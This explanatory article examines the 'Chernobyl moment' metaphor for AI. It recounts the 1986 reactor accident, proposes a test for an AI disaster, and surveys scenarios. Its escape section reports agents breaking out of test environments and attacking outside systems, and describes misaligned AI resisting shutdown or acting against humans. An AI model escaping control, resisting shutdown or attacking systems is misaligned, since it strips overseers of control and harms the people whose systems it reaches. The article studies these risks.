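# The "Chernobyl moment" in AI safety: what a public AI catastrophe would look like and why people fear it

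## What happened at Chernobyl and what the phrase means for AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "Chernobyl moment" is a large public disaster that people blame on AI and that sharply changes policy or opinion on the technology. The phrase refers to the explosion of a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. Researchers, company heads and journalists have used it often since 2025, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some mean an accident that would wreck public trust in AI and stall its progress. Others think that governments will regulate AI only after a sizable disaster. A few fear that AI developers are working with the same hurry and concealment that led to Chernobyl.

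Each of these readings depends on facts about the 1986 accident, and some of what people commonly remember is outdated. In particular, the story that reckless operators switched off the safety systems comes from an early account that investigators later corrected.

### The accident

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet reactor design in which water boils in tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction. The water carries heat away and also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when more water boils the reaction can speed up, producing more heat and still more steam. Engineers call the strength of this effect the void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or "voids". The design papers for the RBMK listed it as negative, meaning that extra steam would slow the reaction, but it was positive in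 a core with partly used fuel.

The main official reconstruction of the night is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The staff wanted to test whether a turbine could briefly keep the reactor's cooling pumps running as it coasted to a stop after they cut its steam. At 14:00 on 25 April they blocked the emergency core cooling system, and it stayed blocked until the accident about eleven hours later. The reactor ran at half power for most of that time. Shortly after midnight the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, for reasons nobody has established. The operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, well below the 700 in the test plan. They still went ahead with the test, after withdrawing nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going as xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core.

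At 01:23 the operators shut off the turbine. Four of the eight pumps were running on its power and slowed down, so less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the reaction began to speed up. The emergency shutdown then began driving all the rods into the core together, which exposed a second design flaw. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging beneath the part that absorbs neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so the shutdown briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the power surge destroyed the reactor well before then. The enclosure around the core could withstand two fuel channels bursting at once, but many more burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover.

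The IAEA group thought the control rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the surge, but did not claim to know what started it. The group added that the cause hardly mattered, because several other weaknesses in the reactor could have led to much the same accident.

### What the authorities told the public

The first reports to Moscow were false. In the declassified files collected in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the plant's director reports that the fire is out and the reactor undamaged, and the energy ministry passes on advice that the nearby town of Pripyat does not need to be evacuated. The evacuation began the day after the accident, although the Soviet journalist Vladimir Gubarev later wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the radiation in the town had been obvious within an hour.

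Other countries found out about the accident from Sweden. On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactivity on workers passing through it, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. The same day, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed how to word an announcement. In minutes published by the National Security Archive, Anatoly Dobrynin, a secretary of the Central Committee, pointed out that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway, while Andrei Gromyko asked for a text that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". That evening the main television news carried a 14-second statement, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident for 18 days, according to Time's *Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*.

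The delay itself caused medical harm, because a prompt warning about milk could have prevented many cases of thyroid cancer. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* attributes about 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer to this exposure, using a UN committee's finding that radiation caused roughly a quarter of the cases among people who were under 18 at the time.

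### How the blame moved

Soviet experts first explained the accident to foreigners at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed an unlikely series of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisory group, which had little other evidence, found this plausible and repeated it in its first report. The Soviet leadership already knew this explanation was incomplete. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows from Politburo records that Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government's commission, had told the Politburo on 3 July that the staff had broken rules and that the reactor design was also at fault. He wanted the country to stop building reactors of that type.

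By 1992 the advisory group had two further Soviet investigations to work from, and it took back much of what it had accepted. Its first report had listed three protections that the operators had supposedly disabled:

- The emergency cooling system. The plant's rules allowed staff to block it with the chief engineer's permission, which they had. The group believed that this made no difference to the accident, though it thought that running for so long without the system showed how lightly people took safety.
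- An automatic shutdown that would trigger when both turbines stopped. Normal procedure required staff to block it at low power. Had they left it on, it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.
- A shutdown on low water in the steam drums. The operators had not disabled it. They had failed to reset one of its two levels, and the other still worked.

There was also no rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although there should have been one and the Soviet experts had said in Vienna that there was.

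The operators did break one rule that mattered when they let the reserve of control rods in the core fall below the permitted minimum, the equivalent of 15 rods. But the instruments that calculated this reserve were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators also believed the rule was there to keep power even across the core, and did not know that a low reserve made the void coefficient more dangerous.

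Others in the Soviet nuclear industry had known about the fault in the rods since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered it. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had exposed related weaknesses, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The IAEA group still faulted the operators and harshly criticized their decision to rewrite the test on the spot, but it shifted its main criticism to the reactor's design and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

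The group called what had been missing "safety culture", a term it had coined in its 1986 report. Its *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines this as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers and governments have to give safety enough money, clear lines of responsibility and priority over output, and staff have to be willing to question what they are doing, not just follow procedures mechanically. When the group applied the idea to Chernobyl in 1992, it found safety culture lacking among the designers, manufacturers and regulators as well as in the control room.

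### Why the death tolls differ

Two workers died almost at once and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of the eventual toll run from a few hundred to more than 200,000. No count of deaths can settle the matter, because any extra cancers are lost among the far larger number that would have occurred anyway. Researchers instead estimate the dose that a population received and multiply it by a risk per unit of dose, which they take mostly from studies of other people exposed to radiation, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The result depends heavily on whom they include. Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing on their 2006 study, set three such estimates side by side:

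| People included | Number | Average dose (millisieverts) | Predicted cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees, residents of the strictest control zones | 600,000 | 66 | 4,000 |
| The same, plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 | 9,000 |
| Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 | 16,000 |

The uncertainty range for Europe is wide, from 6,700 to 38,000. An average European receives about 20 millisieverts from natural sources over twenty years, forty times the average dose from Chernobyl.

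The figure of 4,000 became the best known after UN agencies announced it in the WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which also reported that radiation had directly caused fewer than 50 confirmed deaths by then. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, objected that the figure left out everyone who had received a small dose. She estimated about 27,000 deaths worldwide, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000, by multiplying a combined dose of 465,000 person-sieverts by 0.057 deaths per sievert. She discounted a 2009 book's estimate of well over 200,000 because the book drew on material that its authors admitted did not all follow ordinary scientific form.

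Calculations like hers assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and never reaches zero. If that is wrong at very low doses, most of the predicted deaths drop out of the estimate, because most of the people included received very little radiation. Our World in Data doubts the assumption and puts the toll at 300 to 500. The UN's scientific committee on radiation refused to project a number for low doses because of "unacceptable uncertainties", according to the UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011). If the standard assumption holds, the fairest estimate seems to be thousands of deaths, possibly a few tens of thousands. Governments and voters reacted in 1986 without knowing the toll, so an AI disaster would not need a large confirmed number of deaths to have a comparable effect.

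### How the phrase came into the AI debate

People compared AI with nuclear technology before anyone spoke of its "Chernobyl moment", and the wording settled gradually:

- 2018: Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, named Hiroshima and Chernobyl as the deliberate and the negligent disaster of nuclear technology, and warned that AI could bring either kind.
- April 2023: Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, reported a survey in which 36% of researchers thought that decisions by AI could do so. This is related wording only, with no mention of Chernobyl.
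- March 2025: Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* used the phrase for an accident that sets off a public backlash.
- Late 2025: the computer scientist Stuart Russell began to tell of an unnamed AI chief executive who expected governments to act only after a disaster on that scale.
- March 2026: Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, passed on a report in The Economist that heads of AI companies feared such an event.
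- Mid-2026: Angus, in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, passed on a report in Wired that Chinese researchers feared one too, as a result of the race to build superhuman AI.
- November 2026: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, predicted a "Chernobyl" within about a year, as Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reported.

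Older uses of the phrase may well exist. The items from March and mid-2026 are second-hand, so they are better evidence that it was spreading than of any executive's or Chinese researcher's exact words.

### Three meanings

The Just Security article argues that an AI disaster, though bad in itself, would become a "Chernobyl moment" because of the backlash it caused. It describes one large failure, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology, that turns an already worried American public against AI, much as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. The article argues that the resulting wave of restrictive rules would go too far, and that the United States would lose medical and economic benefits and perhaps its lead over China.

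Hinton also expects a reaction, but he wants one. He described an AI-powered attack on energy systems that "we could recover from", and he thought it would make world leaders "sit up and take notice". Used this way, the phrase means a warning that leads to regulation. The same event could also fit the backlash version, because two people could agree on what will go wrong and which laws will follow but disagree about whether those laws are an overreaction. Much of the argument over AI's Chernobyl moment is about how much regulation AI needs.

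The Chinese researchers in Angus's account were worried about what would cause such an accident. One of them compared the race to "driving faster and faster" as the road narrows and the fog thickens. They had in mind an accident caused by haste and secrecy, which is close to what Dobrev meant in blaming Chernobyl on "stupidity and negligence". The lesson for AI depends on which account of Chernobyl one believes. If the operators were mainly at fault, as the Soviet delegation said in 1986, the obvious lesson is to train and supervise the people who use AI. If the 1992 findings are right, the lesson is more about developers and their regulators, because designers may leave known defects in place and one organisation may not report its accidents to another.

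### A working test

An event counts as a Chernobyl moment for AI if it meets four conditions.

1. The event is public. People outside the developer and the government learn of it, whether or not anybody meant them to.
2. People blame it on AI. Investigators, or the public at large, conclude that an AI system caused the harm or made it possible. They may be wrong, and as the six years between the IAEA's two reports show, official findings on the cause can change.
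3. It is large but survivable. The harm is serious enough to hold a country's attention, and institutions remain that can respond.
4. It changes policy. Governments pass laws, stop projects or alter how they supervise AI, or opinion shifts so sharply that they come under heavy pressure to do so.

A dangerous failure is not enough to meet the test. The 1975 Leningrad accident revealed weaknesses in the same type of reactor, but it fails the first and last conditions because the authorities kept it quiet and the industry made few changes. Dobrev's worst case, in which AI escapes human control, fails the third because he did not think humanity would survive it. The test does not require haste or secrecy. Both may make an accident more likely, but a careful developer could also cause a disaster, as could a criminal with a stolen model. Hinton's prediction covers both AI systems that act alone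 and those that people direct.

Because of the fourth condition, nobody can identify a Chernobyl moment on the day it happens. Anyone who predicts one is predicting both that a disaster will occur and that governments will respond to it, and the second prediction could fail even if the first comes true. Hinton hedged on this point, saying that such an event "may be enough" to make people pay attention.

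Several related terms don't require all of the conditions. A "warning shot" is a harmful but survivable AI event that reveals a larger danger in advance. It counts as a warning shot because of what it reveals, even if governments ignore it. A disaster might also transform policy while revealing little about what comes next, for example if a badly tested but ordinary program brought down a hospital network and lawmakers responded with rules for the most advanced models.

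A "fire alarm" does not have to involve any harm. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term in a 2017 essay for a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. A convincing laboratory demonstration could in principle do that, but Yudkowsky argued that no such alarm exists for advanced AI.

"Hindenburg moment" comes closest to the backlash meaning and is the most drastic comparison. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that burned in front of reporters and cameras in New Jersey in 1937. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said in early 2026 that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI ran a real risk of something similar. Tangermann quotes him in an article about Chernobyl, as if the two comparisons were interchangeable, but passenger airships almost disappeared while hundreds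 of nuclear reactors still run.

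## What a public AI catastrophe could look like

People who imagine a future AI disaster usually describe one of four scenarios. Criminals, states or AI systems might attack a power grid or banks. Someone might make a dangerous pathogen with AI help. AI that runs transport, hospitals or markets might go wrong without an attacker. Or an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, might escape its developers' control. Any of these could do enough harm to hold a country's attention. They differ more in how easily anyone could show that AI was responsible, which matters because an event can be a Chernobyl moment for AI only if people blame AI for it.

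### Hinton's and Russell's scenarios

The most specific recent prediction is Hinton's, from an interview that The Guardian published on 3 November 2026. Landymore quotes him as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." According to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026), he described two separate events: an AI-enabled attack on a power grid that causes a massive brownout, and an incident that takes the financial system offline for a week. In Landymore's account, the brownout itself brings down the financial system. If EconoTimes is right, either event alone would fulfil the prediction.

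Hinton also compared the year's incidents involving AI agents, some of which had broken out of test environments, to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident did little physical harm and came seven years before Chernobyl, so his comparison implies that the world has already had a warning.

Russell's version is older and covers much more. He told his story about an unnamed AI chief executive in Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, from December 2025. The executive spoke only of a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The examples and the numbers are Russell's own:

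- a worldwide recession, after attackers use coordinated trades to disrupt the markets
- a breakdown of international communications after cyberattacks
- a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions
- a small engineered pandemic

Russell thought that each could cause "thousands or millions of deaths", directly or through economic collapse, and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. People might start such an event using AI as a tool, or AI systems might start it themselves to warn humans who were trying to shut them down.

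The bottom of Russell's range is close to the middle estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll, and the top is about a thousand times higher. In 2021, Mario Herger, a technology analyst in Silicon Valley, set a similar minimum for what he called an "AI Pearl Harbor". He thought governments would take AI safety seriously only after an attack in which AI killed thousands of people or stole hundreds of billions of euros from a government (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*). Russell's and Herger's thresholds are probably higher than they need to be, because a week without working banks could change policy even if hardly anyone died.

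### Attacks on power grids and finance

To cause a brownout on the scale Hinton has in mind, attackers would have to find a flaw in software that a utility uses, get into its network, reach the computers that control the equipment, and do enough damage that staff could not quickly restore power. An attack on banks would follow the same steps, except that the last would be to block or corrupt payment records. Each step used to take scarce skill and a lot of time. AI reduces the skill and time needed, whether a person directs it or an AI agent works through the steps alone.

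Defenders use the same tools, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). The article also describes a Google report on criminals who use language models and agents to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Publishing a patch therefore increases the risk to anyone who is slow to install it. AI can also make victims more vulnerable, because the code it writes may contain unnoticed flaws (Just Security, 2025).

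On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

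All this makes an attempt on a grid or a bank more likely, but it is weaker evidence that an attempt would succeed on Hinton's scale. In December 2015, before AI could help much, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. An attack would have to prevent that kind of repair to cause a national emergency.

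If one did, the people in most danger would be those who depend on medical machines and those without heating or cooling in extreme weather. Water pumps and phone masts would also stop once their backup power ran out. In a week without banking, people with little cash would soon have trouble buying food and medicine, and employers could not pay wages.

The public would notice within minutes, which easily meets the first condition of the test, and a country could recover from most attacks of this sort. Blaming AI would be harder, because malicious code on a victim's computer is poor evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. The best evidence would be the record of what someone asked the model to do, which only the developer has, or only the attackers if they ran an open model on their own machines. Even if investigators established AI's role, a government might treat the attack as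 a crime or an act of war and punish the gang or state behind it without changing any rule on AI. That would be more difficult if an AI agent had acted alone.

Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and near misses, described a far more extreme case to Cuthbertson, in which an attack paralyses all the world's networked computers at once. Such an attack would probably require a form of AI that did not exist when the article appeared in April 2025. It might also fail the test's third condition, because the institutions that would have to respond depend on the same computers.

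### A pathogen made with AI help

A model could give someone without scientific training the knowledge to make a dangerous microbe, and help them when their attempts went wrong. That person would still have to get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the microbe. If the disease passed easily between people, it would spread without further effort.

The main reason for concern is what AI companies have said about their own products. In early 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", according to Just Security. OpenAI was referring only to known threats and predicting what its models could do, not reporting that anyone had used them this way. Models have improved a great deal since. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that Dario Amodei,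 the head of the AI company Anthropic, was still warning in November 2026 that malign actors could use AI to make biological weapons.

Sceptics reply that the main obstacle has always been practical skill rather than information. People learn laboratory work by doing it, often over years and with many failures, and an AI cannot do the physical work for them. This is a good reason to doubt that a complete novice would succeed soon, but it is much less reassuring about someone who already has some training and a laboratory and needs help with only one or two steps.

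A contagious disease could hurt anyone, though old and sick people and countries with weak health services would probably suffer most. Doctors would notice unusual cases after days or weeks, and the public would hear of an outbreak before anyone knew it was deliberate. Finding the person responsible could take years. The FBI did not name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, until 2008. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

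AI's role would be even harder to establish, because a microbe carries no trace of the advice someone followed to make it. Investigators would have to find the culprit and then the culprit's conversations with a model. A pathogen therefore does worst on the second condition, although it could easily be the deadliest of the four. It might also fail the third if the outbreak grew beyond what governments could contain. The policy response would surely be strong, but until somebody proved that AI had helped, most of it would target laboratories and companies that sell genetic material.

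### Faults in systems that AI runs

McGregor thinks neglect is a likely path to disaster, and Cuthbertson's article opens with a near-disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the computer and did not pass the alarm up the chain of command. The AI Incident Database lists this as its first incident, although the computer was nothing like modern AI. Cuthbertson suggests that an AI in Petrov's job might have followed procedure.

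The same weakness can exist on a smaller scale in any system where software replaces a human or mechanical check. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, relied on software for safety functions that earlier machines had carried out in hardware. Errors in the code gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and badly injuring others. A hospital that relied on AI to set doses or decide which patients to see first could harm many more people in the same way.

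Small faults of this kind usually stay small. The best-known account of why some do not is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, brings up in connection with the outages of November 2026. Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to disaster:

- Interactive complexity. The parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see.
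- Tight coupling. One step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so people have no time to step in before a fault spreads.

In a system with both properties, he argued, ordinary faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, since they add more parts that can interact. At Three Mile Island, his main example, a valve stuck open while a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, although it was losing water.

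Two of the November 2026 failures fit this pattern well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said a flood of data on its telecommunications network had destabilised old air traffic control equipment, disrupting radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of its 22 main control centres. Controllers could not safely guess where aircraft were, so the agency stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026). Microsoft's failure, which lasted nearly a day, had three causes that might each have been harmless alone: a bug that had gone unnoticed in its network since July, a rise in traffic and a fall in server capacity.

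Some scholars think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that careful organisations ran them for years with very few accidents. Chernobyl also fits his theory imperfectly, because the designers knew about several of the reactor's faults and could have corrected them. But nobody in this debate denies that tight coupling makes a fault more damaging once it occurs.

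AI could strengthen both of Perrow's properties. Nobody programs a model's behaviour line by line, so engineers find it harder to predict how the model will interact with other software. Models also act faster than people can check. Because many organisations rely on the same few models, one fault could appear in hundreds of places on the same day. Something similar happened in financial markets with simpler programs on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss that afternoon, but US regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

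The victims of such a fault would be passengers, patients or savers, depending on where it occurred. The public would learn of a plane crash or a market crash at once, but a medical fault could go unnoticed for months because some seriously ill patients die anyway. Blame would be easier to establish than after an attack, since the operator knows that AI was running the system and usually has records of what it did. However, the fault might be too small to become a national disaster, because a single self-driving car can kill only a few people and most hospitals would catch a fault before it reached the whole country. Even a national disaster might lead only to new rules for aviation or medical devices, and not for the companies that build the most advanced models.

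### An agent that escapes its developers' control

An agent could escape its developer's control without aiming to harm people. The developer might give it a difficult task in a closed test environment, and the agent might exploit a flaw to reach the internet and get resources that would help it finish. It could then break into other computers for the data or computing power it needs. This would harm the computers' owners first, then anyone who relies on their services. Several agents got as far as attacking outside systems in 2026, but the harm was limited.

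The more serious version involves misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The system might resist attempts to stop it, or treat them as another problem to solve. Hinton described this danger to Kennedy in November 2026. He said a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted", and he thought there was a significant chance that AI would exterminate humanity. He also thought AI was close to improving itself without human help, which could quickly lead to superintelligence.

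The developer would often be the first to know about an escape and might prefer to keep it quiet, as the Soviet authorities did with the Leningrad accident of 1975. If the victims noticed the intrusion first, they might mistake the agent for a human hacker. But once investigators had the developer's records, the case against AI would be stronger than in the other three kinds of failure, because no criminal or foreign state would share the blame. The obvious response would be to regulate the companies that build such agents.

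The third condition is harder to meet. Developers may catch an agent before it does much damage, as they have so far, and an agent powerful enough to do what Hinton fears would leave nobody to pass new laws. A Chernobyl moment would require an agent that could cause a national disaster but couldn't prevent people from recovering. Such agents may well exist for a time. A system can be very good at breaking into computers and still plan badly over weeks or months, and the people defending against it would have AI of their own. How long that period would last depends on how fast AI improves, and Hinton evidently expects it to be short.

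### Who gets the blame: the outages of November 2026

After Chernobyl, investigators spent six years revising their explanation, but they never doubted that a nuclear reactor had exploded. With AI, people may disagree about whether the technology had any part in the event at all. They did so over a series of American technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. Grantham-Philips and colleagues and Lichtenberg report these causes:

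| Date | What failed | Cause given by the operator or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November (12 November in Lichtenberg's account) | Microsoft email and workplace services | Bug in a network fix from the summer, with higher traffic and less server capacity |
| 13 November | Flights across the United States | Flood of data that upset old air traffic control equipment; root cause still under investigation on 17 November |
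| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | Internal update |
| 17 November | Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

Officials saw no connection between the failures. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, state involvement or a malign actor, and the companies also reported no evidence of a link or an attack. Microsoft added that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its failure.

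Speculation about AI spread widely after flights were grounded on 13 November. On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, added to it when he told Fox News that someone he had spoken to in the technology industry, whom he would not name, believed the cause was "the SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The theory was that programs that write and repair their own code change things faster than older systems can handle. Mullin compared this to changing one thing in a house and finding that everything else changes too. In the same interview he said that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, and that the incidents were unrelated.

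Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that AI had caused the grounding of flights. He blamed L3Harris, a contractor that had been upgrading the network on a busy Friday afternoon (Tangermann, 2026, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*). People suspected AI partly because the FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft only days before. That timing is a reason to investigate the tool, but it is weak evidence on its own, since the contractor's upgrade was even closer to the failure.

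Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and well-known critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the "intuition" of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He offered no proof, but suggested that outside researchers might find some in public logs. His doubt has some basis, because "a software bug" leaves open whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, and whether anyone checked it properly. Companies now use AI for much of their programming, and one that blamed its own AI tools would risk lawsuits. The official explanations are better supported than the theory about AI, but most of them do not rule it out.

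The NSA's failure is the only one that an official specifically linked to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities had urged everyone to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Without AI, the network might have stayed online that day. But finding the flaws was useful, because criminals might otherwise have found them first. People could accurately blame either AI or the maintenance staff for the outage.

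Real attacks in the same weeks added to the confusion. Matthews (2026) reports in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* that researchers had found malicious code in scripts from the software company Optimizely, which 178 organisations used, including CNN and HSBC. A breach of an unclassified CIA system also became public on 24 November. Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, called the outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack", without evidence that they were connected.

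Many voters agreed with her. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely US voters between 18 and 22 November, 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were unsure. Rasmussen's description of the problems mentioned "over 100 websites", probably the victims of the Optimizely attack, so some respondents may have had a real attack in mind. None of the three answers mentioned AI, so the poll cannot show how many people blamed it. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a poll from about the same time, found that 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks.

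People acted on their fears before anyone could confirm or dismiss them. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) describes shoppers stocking up on essentials and rumours of a coming blackout spreading online. The outages were public and large, but the country came through them easily. They fell short of a Chernobyl moment mainly because no investigator, and no clear majority of the public, concluded that AI was the cause. After a disaster with many deaths, investigators and the public might reach that conclusion sooner, with just as little evidence. The central government system for reporting AI incidents that Just Security proposed in 2025 would help, because investigators would at least know where AI was in use and how it had failed before.

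### How likely is a disaster?

Forecasts of an AI disaster are hard to compare, because the forecasters have different events in mind and often set no deadline. Four of the better-known ones are worded roughly as follows:

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey that Bove reported in 2023 | AI decisions cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% agreed that it was plausible |
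| Heads of AI companies, in Whitworth's article | AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity | None | Amodei 25%, Elon Musk 20%, Sundar Pichai of Google 10% |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, November 2026 | Ransomware that uses AI-powered malware hits British infrastructure | Before 2028 | "Highly likely" |
| Hinton, November 2026 | "We'll see Chernobyl" | End of 2027 | None given |

The first two provide little information about a Chernobyl moment. Many of the catastrophes they cover would be too large to survive, let alone learn from, and a person can call an event plausible while thinking it very improbable. The 36% is the share of researchers who agreed with a statement, not the probability of the catastrophe.

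The British forecast, reported by EconoTimes, is the most useful because people can later check whether it came true. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. British intelligence assessments normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90%, so the centre was quite confident if it followed that practice. But a short attack on one water company would be enough to fulfil the forecast.

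Hinton's prediction is the only one of the four specifically about a Chernobyl moment, and it is the vaguest about what would count as one. He did not say how many people a brownout would have to affect, or for how long. If an AI agent had caused the grounding of flights on 13 November, readers would have disagreed about whether that fulfilled the prediction.

A serious AI-assisted attack on infrastructure by the end of 2027 seems probable, given the British forecast and the increase in attacks during autumn 2026. A disaster that meets all four conditions by then is much less certain. In May 2021, criminals used ordinary ransomware against Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol, and the government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. That attack was public and survivable, and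 it changed policy. If criminals used AI in a similar attack, the government might again respond with rules for pipelines.

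## The view that a disaster must be prevented so that AI can keep advancing

Some people who want AI to advance quickly worry that a single bad accident could hold the technology back for decades. They think the public reaction to a disaster would do far more harm than the measures needed to prevent it, a view that doesn't require believing that AI threatens humanity's survival. They therefore see modest government oversight now as a way to reduce the risk of much harsher rules later.

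Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this case most fully in their March 2025 article in Just Security. President Trump had just asked his advisers for a plan to keep America dominant in AI, and his administration was reportedly preparing to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. The researchers argued that these two aims conflicted.

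### How one accident could stop AI

The argument has four steps:

1. An accident destroys trust. Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. The precedent is nuclear power, which more than half of Americans wanted to expand in the early 1970s. By 1984, five years after Three Mile Island and two years before Chernobyl, nearly two thirds opposed expansion.
2. Heavy regulation follows. Frightened voters demand action, and lawmakers who have little data on what went wrong restrict the whole technology instead of the part that failed.
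3. Progress stalls. New drugs arrive later, the economy gains less from AI, and national security suffers.
4. The United States loses its lead. China overtakes it in economic and military uses of AI, and other countries look elsewhere for a model of how to govern the technology. They might choose the European Union's rules, which the article considers too burdensome, or those of China, which has exported AI surveillance technology to more than 83 countries.

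The article links both nuclear accidents to steep falls in reactor construction and argues that the world is still suffering from them. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and came to depend more on Russian fuel. A shortage of nuclear electricity now holds back AI, because data centres need so much power.

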